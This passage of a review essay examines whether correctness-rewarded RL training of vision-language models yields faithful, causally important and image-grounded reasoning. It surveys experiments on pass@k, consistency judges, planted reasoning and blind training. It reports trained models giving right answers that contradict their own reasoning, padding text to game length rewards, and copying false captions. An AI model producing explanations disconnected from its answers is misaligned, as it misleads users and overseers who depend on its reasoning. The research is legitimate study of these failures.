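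Lai and colleagues suggest that the model lost accuracy because, without medical rationales to learn from, it relied on reasoning patterns from its general training, which produce invented or irrelevant steps on medical images. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning and its fit to the domain matter, and that the mere presence of reasoning doesn't help. This is plausible, but they didn't grade the rationales, so the experiment shows the loss of accuracy but not its cause. They also found that responses quickly became shorter during training, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's had grown longer.

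The printed examples for Med-R1 and MedVLM-R1 each include an answer about a mammogram, and both answers describe it as "a type of X-ray used to detect abnormalities in the breast tissue". Separate teams trained the two models with rewards that checked only tags and answers, so the wording almost certainly comes from Qwen2-VL, which both teams started from. One shared description doesn't prove that all the text is inherited, but it is what we would expect if training elicited explanations the base model could already produce.

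### "But wait!"

Lai and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, which had already learned from written examples how to respond to requests. The model may have picked up its style of explanation from those examples. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, started from the version of Qwen2-VL-2B without this tuning. They trained it on synthetic questions about the positions, depth and number of objects, rewarding correct answers and the required format, and called the result VisualThinker-R1-Zero.

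At first, the model often wrote HTML code instead of an answer. Training soon suppressed the code, and the responses became shorter. They then grew longer again while accuracy rose, and the model began to revise its judgments. In one response, it writes that a bed is not above a doorway, then adds, "But wait! I can think of something else." DeepSeek had described similar reversals in its text-only model as an "aha moment".

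On CV-Bench, a test of spatial questions about real images, accuracy rose from 31.38% to 59.47%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and answers reached 57.84%.

| CV-Bench questions | Untrained | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.69% | 60.02% | 59.64% |
| Spatial relations | 22.46% | 68.92% | 66.76% |
| Depth | 0.16% | 55.00% | 54.16% |
| Distance | 31.66% | 45.83% | 56.66% |

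The depth questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, so random guessing would get half of them right. Poor depth perception can't explain the untrained model's score of 0.16%, so the model was evidently failing to give answers the grader could use. After training, it did little better than chance. On counting, where the untrained model already gave usable answers, the gain was only five points. Much of the headline improvement therefore looks like learning to answer in the required form, which is a very basic kind of elicitation.

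The same team also trained the instruction-tuned version, and its explanations became trivial. When asked whether a box or a desk is closer to the camera, the model writes that it will measure the camera's distance to each, and then answers "box". It cannot measure anything and reports no measurements. Yet its accuracy on CV-Bench rose from 55.64% to at least 63.57%, depending on the set-up, which is higher than that of VisualThinker, whose explanations were more interesting.

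Zhou, Li and colleagues tried two remedies. They first froze either the vision encoder or the language model during training, in case one part was improving instead of the reasoning. Both variants answered more accurately than the model with both parts trained, but still wrote short, trivial text. They then added 0.001 to the reward for every token. Responses grew much longer, but accuracy barely changed. In one response, the model states that a giraffe is not above a person, that the person is not below the giraffe, and so on until it reaches the length limit.

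If a model writes phrases such as "But wait" more often after training, that is poor evidence that it reasons better. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) reports a search for words such as "re-check" and "re-evaluate" in responses to visual mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already used them before any reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards. In MM-Eureka, a version trained with GRPO, they were about twice as frequent, but responses containing them were right 18.68% of the time, compared with 20.17% for such responses from the starting model. Models may second-guess themselves more on hard problems, which would lower those figures even if the second look helped. This doesn't settle whether VisualThinker's starting model, an earlier one in the same series, used these words, because nobody in either project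 searched its samples.

### Added ability or sharper habits

The broader dispute began in earnest with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training with right-or-wrong rewards. In almost every comparison, the trained model solved more problems when each model got one attempt, but the starting model solved more when each got tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32B starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart did. By this account, training *sharpens* a model, which means that it concentrates probability on solutions the model already had and loses some rarer ones.

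Most of this evidence is text-only, including the findings that the starting model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions (based on just two competition problems) and that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning does extend what a model can solve. But Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry questions with diagrams and tested it on visual mathematics, with multiple-choice questions removed to limit guessing. The curves crossed there too. The researchers manually checked the reasoning for eight of the hardest problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting and trained models had each written at least one correct chain of thought for seven of the eight.

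That is the best direct evidence that a multimodal model can write sound reasoning before this kind of training. The evidence comes from an instruction-tuned starting model and eight mathematics problems, where a correct derivation is also a good explanation, so it can't be extended to radiology.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky answers. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained models in their text-only mathematics experiments outperform the starting model at every number of attempts. The two results are compatible if many of the starting model's successes at high numbers of attempts came from faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked reasoning by hand, but only on small sets of problems. The stricter measure is clearly the right one for studying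 where explanations come from, though it still depends on whoever grades the reasoning.

The strongest multimodal evidence for new ability comes from mazes. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of mazes and asked for the moves from start to goal. They trained it on paths of up to five steps and also tested it on longer ones.

| Steps in the path | Before, 1 attempt | Before, 1,024 attempts | After, 1 attempt | After, 1,024 attempts |
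|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 100% | 74.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 32.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 41.0% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On mazes that took five steps to solve, the starting model never succeeded, while the trained model solved every maze within 128 attempts. Ordinary sharpening can't account for that. But the starting model did worse than chance, because its tendencies kept it away from the right sequences of moves. A program that chose five moves at random would have a 63% chance of finding the right path at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model does far better than chance, even on six-step paths it never trained on.

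Shen and colleagues, however, gave the model partial credit for each correct move before its first mistake. They judged a plain correctness reward insufficient because the model might never reach the goal early in training. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a multimodal model can do when the reward contains information about the steps, but not that a right-or-wrong reward can do the same. The gains also carried over only in part to real maps. On long questions about transit networks, accuracy rose from 6.00% to 7.47%.

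In medicine, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, trained models on single tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and measured how often they answered correctly in one attempt and at least once in sixteen. Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy when the starting model was already right at least sometimes. It had little effect on other kinds of images, and it sometimes lowered the sixteen-attempt score. Supervised training on medical data raised both scores. Because the tasks were multiple-choice, guessing inflates the sixteen-attempt scores, so small changes in them are weak evidence.

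In a side experiment, they attached a simple classifier to the untrained model's vision encoder, and it identified types of blood cell with 96.19% accuracy. When asked the same question in words, the whole model scored 13.16%. The visual information was available, but the language side wasn't using it, and it took supervised training to raise the score to 76.00%. QoQ-Med, an existing medical model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 13.95%.

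Studies of the models' internals also suggest that training changes how models use visual information more than how they perceive it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, located the important changes in the middle and late layers of vision-language models. Freezing those layers during training removed most of the gains. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, studied models acting in simulated environments and found that the vision encoder stayed about as informative as before, while the language layers came to carry more visual information. These findings do not establish whether the models' explanations also improve.

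Text-only studies disagree about how training affects a model's internals. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. Both findings could be right, because a model can develop new internal features without gaining new solutions.

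The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which is also about text-only models, argues that training builds new solutions by improving steps the model could already perform. Such improvements could make a very rare solution common. If a solution takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 59% of the time.

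*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach small text-only models to combine two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Three models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw them combined. Before reinforcement learning, none solved any combined problem in the held-out test, with 64 attempts at each. Afterward, two still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 47.6%. Qu found in the logs that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start from. When 100 worked combinations were added before reinforcement learning, all three models improved substantially under the same training.

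Qu concludes that there is no general answer to whether training creates new ability, because it depends on what the starting model can reach. This is persuasive, and it makes the first premise less demanding than it sounds, since good explanations could be very rare at the start and still become common. But Qu's reward required every intermediate step to be right. A reward for the final answer alone gives a rare good explanation the same score as any other text that ends in the right letter.

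## Whether the explanation and the answer depend on each other

The second premise is that a good explanation makes a right answer more likely. This is hard to test directly because someone would first have to decide which explanations are good. Most experiments address the more basic question of whether the explanation and the answer depend much on each other.

### Three tests

*Consistency* means that the model gives the answer its chain of thought reaches. *Causal importance* means that the answer changes when someone cuts short or alters the chain of thought. *Sufficiency* means that a reader can recover the answer from the chain of thought alone.

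A text can pass any one of these tests and still fail another. In the earlier question about the shoulder scan, B is damage to the rim of the socket and C is a bone fracture. Suppose three models each write a different text and then answer B.

| Text before the answer "B" | What the model answers without the text | Consistency | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The scan points to option B." | B | Pass | Fail | Fail, once the stated answer is deleted |
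| "The bone is cracked, so this is a fracture." | A | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "The rim of cartilage around the socket is torn." | B | Pass | Fail | Pass |

A correctness reward permits the middle row, even though it looks perverse. If mentioning fractures happens to make the model more likely to pick B, and B is right, training reinforces mentioning fractures.

An explanation is faithful in the strong sense if it truly describes the process inside the model that produced the answer. A text could pass all three tests without being faithful in this sense. For example, a label in the corner of the scan might lead the model to write that the rim is torn, and its answer might then depend on that sentence. Several of the papers below use "faithful" to mean only "consistent".

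Causal importance is closest to the second premise, since a text that never changes the answer can't make it right more often. But causal importance alone doesn't establish the premise, because a text can also change a right answer into a wrong one.

### Right answers after contradictory reasoning

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured how consistent a model's reasoning was with its final answer, before and after training that rewarded only correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on ViRL, a collection of image questions, then tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, three in visual mathematics and two covering many subjects. A judge model extracted the conclusion from each chain of thought and compared it with the final answer. In one response, the model works out that X is −11 but answers 10. A correctness reward gives this response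 full marks if the reference answer is 10.

Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both right and consistent with the reasoning barely changed, going from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share that were right but inconsistent with the reasoning grew from 1.7% to 6.2%.

The newly right answers did not necessarily all come with contradictory reasoning, since training changed the responses to other questions too. But anyone who trusts an answer only when the reasoning leads to it gained almost nothing from the training and would have done better to stop it early. Consistent accuracy peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then declined until training ended at step 140. The share of all responses, right and wrong, that were inconsistent rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

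Consistent accuracy slipped from 49.40% to 48.84% on the 1,990 multiple-choice questions but rose from 38.63% to 41.57% on the 510 open-ended ones. The gain is only 15 questions, but a difference in this direction is expected because a guess is more likely to be right on a multiple-choice question. The mismatches Jia and colleagues saw most often on multiple-choice questions were the model reasoning to one option but giving the letter of another, and the model picking the option nearest to its result.

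Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the judge's errors. The judge read only text, so when the options appeared inside the picture, it could not match a letter to the object the model had described. It also sometimes mistook an early guess that the model later changed for its conclusion. These errors also affect the untrained model's score, so they can't easily explain the rise in measured inconsistency from about 5% to 19%.

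*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in four Qwen models of two to seven billion parameters, trained on spatial questions, visual mathematics and picture puzzles with rewards for correctness and format. GPT-5 labelled about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training for consistency. Inconsistency persisted throughout and often grew. It was lower on spatial questions, which the model can often answer at a glance, and higher on mathematics and puzzles. The highest rate was 100%, for the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on a puzzle test where 51.1% of its answers were right. That rate may mostly reflect text that reached no recognisable conclusion, which the paper also counts as inconsistent.

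They also report that when the text and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the text's conclusion. This helps explain the drift. When the model reasons to a wrong conclusion but can pick the right option from the picture, it earns the reward by abandoning that conclusion. Training then reinforces the whole response, including the bad reasoning.

However, inconsistency is not always a sign of cheating. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, roughly two thirds of the inconsistent responses at the end of training were also wrong. Many of these are probably failed attempts in which the model's reasoning broke down and it then guessed.

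Larger models start out more consistent, but when Jia and colleagues trained a 3B model alongside the 7B one, right-but-inconsistent answers became more common in both. The training questions made more difference than model size. When they trained the 7B model on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems, its accuracy on the image benchmarks still rose from 49.12% to 51.96%, and inconsistency fell from 5.04% to 3.44%. In the comparison run on the ViRL image data, inconsistency ended at 8.24%. The two datasets differ in much more than the presence of pictures, so this doesn't show that images cause the problem. The 8.24% is also far below the 19% from the main experiment on the same data, which is a reason not to read much into the exact size of the drift toward inconsistency in any single run.

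### Ranking the right answers

Jia and colleagues tried three ways of adding a reward for the reasoning. One used a process reward model, a network trained to mark each step as right or wrong. Another had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, score each chain of thought separately from 0 to 1. The third, which they call the groupwise ranking reward, had the same language model compare all the correct rollouts for a question and rank them, allowing ties.

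If n rollouts are right, rollout i gets the score

sᵢ = (bᵢ + cᵢ/2) / (n − 1)

where bᵢ is the number of right rollouts ranked below it and cᵢ is the number tied with it. The ranking reward is sᵢ minus the average score of the right rollouts, and it comes on top of the usual 1 for a right answer. Wrong rollouts still get 0.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are right. The judge ranks the first highest, ties the next two and ranks the fourth lowest. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their ranking rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

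| Rollout | Total reward | Advantage with ranking | Advantage without ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, ranked first | 1.5 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Right, tied in the middle (two rollouts) | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Right, ranked last | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wrong (four rollouts) | 0 | −0.89 | −1.00 |

Training no longer reinforces the worst correct responses. The ranking also lets the model learn from groups in which all eight rollouts are correct, which provide no learning signal in ordinary GRPO.

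| Training | Accuracy | Right but inconsistent | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Correctness reward only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With step-by-step marks | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Most of the improvement in consistency comes from having a language model read the reasoning at all. Ranking the responses adds 2.4 points of consistent accuracy over scoring them separately. Jia and colleagues attribute this to steadier judgments. When they repeated the scoring four times on the same responses, the average variance of the reward was 0.016 for ranking and 0.026 for separate scores. Part of that difference may arise simply because the ranking reward is always zero for wrong answers. Step-by-step marks from the process reward model did badly, probably because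 the responses drifted away from the kind of text it had learned to mark.

The ranking judge received the question, the reference answer and the candidate responses, but not the image. It can therefore reward a coherent argument, but it can't catch false claims about the image.

Cao and colleagues trained a small text classifier on GPT-5's labels to serve as the judge. It agreed with those labels 87% of the time on held-out examples and 81% on mathematics. Adding its score to the reward made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more accurate and more consistent on all five of their tests. On one puzzle test, inconsistency fell from 16.29% to 3.37% while accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%, so a reward for correctness alone would hardly have distinguished the two versions of the model.

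The results were mixed for the smaller models. On one mathematics test, the 2B model's accuracy fell from 15.36% to 11.71%, and its inconsistency rose from 46.96% to 54.78%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning, so there is little reasoning to check for consistency when assigning the reward. If so, the first premise does not hold for these models.

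How the rewards are combined also matters. When Cao and colleagues added the two rewards before computing advantages, inconsistency fell to about 1% or less on three of five tests, but accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower on all five than when they scaled each reward separately. Late in training, the rollouts in a group are often all right or all wrong, so the consistency score accounts for nearly all the variation in the summed reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that variation. The model can then raise its reward by making its explanation and answer agree more, whether or not the answer is right.

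### Misleading captions, planted reasoning and no reasoning

One can also interfere with the text and see what happens to the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, did this with five open models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning, in some cases after supervised training on written reasoning. The questions were about simple matters such as counting objects or telling which of two things is closer. The researchers interfered in three ways:

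- They put a false caption before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs."
- They began the model's own chain of thought with a false statement and let it continue from there.
- They filled the think tags with a line saying that this should be the final answer, so that the model had to answer without reasoning.

Removing the reasoning did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose in twelve, fell in twelve and stayed the same in one. The largest drop was 2.25 points and the largest gain 6.15. The models became less certain of their answers, so the text had some effect on them. Mei and colleagues turn such uncertainty into a reward in their work on hateful memes. Similar accuracy could also hide right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right. Even so, the written reasoning did little to help the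 models answer correctly on these benchmarks, which agrees with Lai and colleagues' findings for their medical models.

False captions and planted reasoning both lowered accuracy substantially. Their content caused the drop, because an empty caption ("This is an image.") made almost no difference and a correct one raised accuracy. So text can change these models' answers, but this doesn't show that the models depend on text they write themselves, which may only express answers they would have given anyway.

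Some models often answered correctly even when a false statement was planted in their reasoning, but these models were also the least consistent. The rest of their reasoning agreed with the false statement, and their answer then contradicted it. This also happened when nothing was planted. When asked how many curtains were in a picture, one model generated a long argument that there was only one, then selected two, the correct answer. Models whose answers followed their reasoning more closely, such as Vision-R1, were easier to mislead.

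Causal importance has a drawback, because if the answer depends on the text, bad text produces bad answers. Ideally, the model would notice the false statement, correct it in writing and answer in line with the correction. Vision-R1 occasionally does something like this. After a planted claim that a boat is far from some potted plants, it writes "Wait, no, wait" and reaches the right answer, but it does so by quoting a description of the picture that it was never given.

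Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on four closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These lost less accuracy and were much more consistent, which suggests that the failures aren't inherent in the task. But the comparison is limited because the researchers could only ask the closed models to start from the false statement, whereas they could force the open models to. The companies also don't fully disclose how they train their models, and the models do some reasoning that users can't see, so the visible text may be a write-up of an answer the model had already reached.

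A model's reasoning could also be consistent with its answer and still be poor. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that a picture contained no bananas, it counted four, reasoned that the question was probably a logic puzzle in which it should accept the premise, and answered zero. The answer follows from the reasoning, which is open enough for a reader to see where the model went wrong.

These experiments used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge consistency. To check its ratings, Zhao and colleagues had eight people label 600 responses, with three labels for each. Its ratings matched the majority label 91.8% of the time and were slightly too strict. It rated 65.3% of responses as consistent, while people rated 70.8% as consistent.

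### What happened during training

The five open models came from different training recipes, so comparing them can't show what a correctness reward does. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves with GRPO, using about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting. A response scored 0.1 for the right format and 1 if the answer was also right. In some runs, they added 2,100 geometry problems, hoping that mathematics would encourage more careful reasoning.

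Accuracy rose and consistency generally declined, with or without the geometry problems. Jeddi and colleagues had seen consistency rise and then fall in their puzzle experiments. Zhao and colleagues used no KL penalty, but Jia and colleagues did, so leaving it out can't be the whole cause of the decline.

In another set of runs, the researchers added captions or opening lines of reasoning to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Half of these were true and half were false, so that the model could not simply learn to distrust them all. Afterwards the model resisted false captions much better, often by describing the scene itself before answering. It improved less at resisting false reasoning, and consistency still gradually declined.

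Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than they varied between datasets. This is a serious caveat for the literature, since many of its comparisons rest on one run each. The drift itself is better supported, because three teams found it with different data.

Zhao and colleagues then gave credit for a right answer only if the judge also found it consistent with the reasoning. With this change alone, accuracy and consistency stayed close together, and the share of answers to ordinary questions that were both right and consistent generally rose. But when they combined it with the added captions and planted reasoning, training became unstable and often collapsed.

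In one example, the model is asked what lies between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a false caption that mentions celery sticks. It writes only that the item is celery sticks and answers "celery sticks", but the picture shows carrot sticks. A model trained with the captions but without the consistency reward describes the three items and answers correctly.

When the model copied the caption, its explanation and answer always agreed. Half the captions in training were true, so copying earned full reward about half the time. Working from the picture required a longer argument, which the model could get wrong or fail to follow. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the starting model couldn't tell good textual cues from bad ones. A consistency reward can't provide that ability, and here it strengthened the incentive to copy.

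### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

The most thorough measurements of the other two properties come from text-only models. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for each.

For causal importance, they take a finished response with T tokens of reasoning and a final answer y. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to y. They do this for every k and compare each pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full text:

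CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS( pₖ , p_T )

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the answer y and anything else. JS is zero when pₖ and p_T are equal, and with base-2 logarithms it is at most 1.

Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 25% until it writes one decisive sentence, and 95% from then on. The divergence between 25% and 95% is 0.42. If the decisive sentence comes 80% of the way through the text, the score is 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.34. If it comes 10% of the way through, the score is only 0.04, although the answer depends on that sentence just as much. A low score can therefore mean either that the answer was already settled before the model wrote anything, or that the model put the important point first, as a good radiology report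 might well do.

For sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which has to follow the reasoning and report where it leads. It does this once with the original question and once without:

SR = 1 if the two reported answers agree, and 0 otherwise

The idea is that seeing the question adds nothing if the reasoning is complete. Yu and colleagues call the test permissive because a text can pass without containing every step. A second verifier gave almost the same scores. Read literally, the formula would also give full marks when the verifier finds no answer either time, but they report scores near zero for vague text, which suggests that they didn't count such cases. The formula also never compares the verifier's answer with the model's own, so it doesn't check consistency.

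### Forty puzzles in text

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of text puzzle, including sudoku, ciphers, geometry and operations on grids of numbers. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

Both properties rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. In geometry, the trained model wrote out equations and worked through them. On grids of numbers, it learned to get more answers right while writing little more than a restatement of the instructions.

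Yu and colleagues also trained a second set of models on the same tasks, telling them to answer directly without written reasoning, and the comparison makes these results more convincing. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned in writing finished about 5 points lower on average than the ones that answered directly. On the remaining tasks, they finished 18 points higher. This comparison doesn't depend on where the decisive sentence comes in the text, so it supports the simpler reading of the low scores, which is that the written reasoning wasn't helping on those tasks.

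The second premise therefore holds for only some tasks, even with the same model and reward. When a task is hard to do without intermediate steps, text containing those steps leads to more right answers, so training reinforces it. But if the model can learn to produce the answer directly, it doesn't need the text to answer correctly.

Tasks whose reasoning scored well before training tended to score well afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. A 1.5B model ended with low scores on most tasks, while a 7B model ended with higher sufficiency on more of them. Switching to Dr. GRPO, which removes the length bias, left the reasoning as uninformative as before on the five tasks tested.

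On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. But the example that Yu and colleagues print from the trained model shows that these scores don't guarantee a sound explanation. The problem asks for the area where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The model's output reaches a contradiction, leaves it unresolved, and gives the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. The explanation is nonsense, but the answer is right and consistent with the text, and a reader could easily recover it from the stated base and height.

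### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the reasoning. The first was to add a little supervised training before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write explanations as if teaching a student. They then trained the model on these explanations, without the final answers.

| Explanations used first | Causal importance after GRPO | Sufficiency after GRPO |
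|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Even the smallest sets had a marked effect. A handful of examples can hardly have taught the model to solve the puzzles, so they probably made it more likely to write out steps it could already perform, which gave reinforcement learning useful text to reinforce. With this remedy, the model no longer trains without explanations to copy, but it needs very few of them.

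The other remedy keeps that idea but adds either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding one property generally improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the verifier doesn't need to see it separately. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained.

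The examples are uneven. When asked to rotate a small grid by 810 degrees, the model trained on correctness alone states that this is the same as 90 degrees and describes a method without carrying it out. The model trained with the causal importance reward writes down the grid and the correct rotated result. But when asked for the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate, a model trained with the same reward fills two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and gives 557 as the answer, although the string has only about twenty digits. The score measures whether the model's answer depends on the text, which is possible even when the text is meaningless.

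Neither reward gives the model new information about the task. Where the starting model almost never succeeded, the extra rewards made the reasoning more specific but didn't reliably raise accuracy.

### From text to images

The correctness reward works the same way for text and images, so training on images should also be able to raise accuracy without making the answer depend on the reasoning. The consistency experiments on images support this. If anything, the problem should be worse with pictures, since a model can often recognise the answer directly, as Cao and colleagues suggest for spatial questions. The count of 19 tasks in 40 depends on the puzzles Yu and colleagues chose and on their use of a 3B text model, so it can't be used to predict how often causal importance or sufficiency would fall for radiology or memes.

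Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on images in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*. They cut the reasoning of 18 vision-language models short at successive points and had each model answer from the remaining text and the image. Models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and the rest of the reasoning mostly increased their confidence in it.

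The later steps did help in some cases. On MathVerse, which contains mathematics problems with diagrams, models trained specifically for reasoning became steadily more accurate as they were allowed to use more of their reasoning text, while ordinary instruction-tuned models changed little. On ScienceQA, which contains school science questions with pictures, accuracy was already high with very little reasoning and stayed about the same with more. The difference between the two datasets resembles the split that Yu and colleagues found between tasks that need intermediate steps and tasks that don't.

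Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also computed a net gain, the share of initially wrong answers that reasoning corrected minus the share of initially right answers that it overturned. For the Qwen3-VL models trained to reason, the net gain was largest when the problem was mostly written out in words, and it shrank as more of the information moved into the diagram. For a second family of models, InternVL3.5, the net gain varied less and was slightly larger on the more visual versions, so the decline in Qwen3-VL may reflect how Alibaba trained those models more than a general effect of pictures.

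These were finished models, and their makers had used more than a correctness reward. The experiment by Yu and colleagues still needs to be repeated with images or sound, with causal importance and sufficiency measured before and after training that rewards only right answers. Their two remedies also need testing in those settings, because they have been shown to work only on text and only with fairly small models.

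Causal importance would be easy to adapt, since one can cut the text short and leave the picture in place. Sufficiency is harder. A verifier given the picture may be able to answer without the explanation, so the picture would have to be withheld. The verifier would still need the list of options, because it couldn't otherwise match a description of torn cartilage to the letter B. This test would be too strict with explanations that refer to the picture, since a radiologist reads an explanation next to the scan, where "the dark line along the lower edge" may be clear. It would also be too lenient, because if the model invents a tear that isn't in the scan and then answers B, the verifier will still recover that answer from the explanation.

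## Whether the explanation rests on the image or the sound

The third premise is that the model can't answer the question as well without the image or sound. This affects whether its explanations are *grounded*, meaning that their claims are true of the image or sound and that the model drew them from it.

A claim in an explanation can be true without being the basis of the answer. A model might write that the lungs in a chest X-ray look clear because most similar texts contain the phrase, then answer "no" because "no" is usually right. If the lungs are in fact clear, a radiologist comparing the text with the scan will find no error. To learn whether the answer relied on the scan, a researcher has to change the scan and see whether the answer changes.

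A model that fails when its images are removed is using them, but it may have been able to do so before training. To find out whether the training images taught it anything, researchers have to train a second copy without them and test both copies with images.

### Training on gray canvases

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues compared four versions of GRPO training for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The first version included each problem's real diagram, the second a caption describing the diagram, the third no picture, and the fourth a plain gray canvas. They ran each version three times for 100 steps and tested the models on 601 new problems.

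| Training input | Accuracy with real diagrams | Gain over the untrained model | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.5% | – | – | – |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 23.8 points | 100% | 3.6 points |
| Captions | 34.6% | 17.1 points | 72% | 3.7 points |
| No picture | 31.2% | 13.7 points | 57% | 4.4 points |
| Gray canvases | 30.0% | 12.5 points | 52% | 3.2 points |

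Training without any diagrams produced about half of the improvement, which Ye and colleagues call a *blind gain*. A model that gets better at setting up equations, for instance, will solve more geometry problems of every kind, whether or not it was trained with diagrams. But all the models needed diagrams at test time, since without them none improved by more than five points.

Learning to give answers in a usable form, which seemed to account for much of VisualThinker's improvement, can't be the main explanation here. On the 497 problems where the untrained model already gave an answer the grading program could read, training on gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain from training on real diagrams. The share was higher with the 7B model, at 78%, but that figure comes from one run of each kind and has a wide margin of error (64% to 92%).

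Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, also trained on Geometry3K. Besides blank images, they tried pairing each problem with a randomly chosen wrong diagram, and keeping the right diagram but deleting the conditions and the question from the text. The table gives average scores on four other tests of visual mathematics.

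| Training input | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Real diagrams and full text | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Wrong diagrams | 42.45% | 54.23% |
| Real diagrams, problem text deleted | 42.34% | 53.51% |

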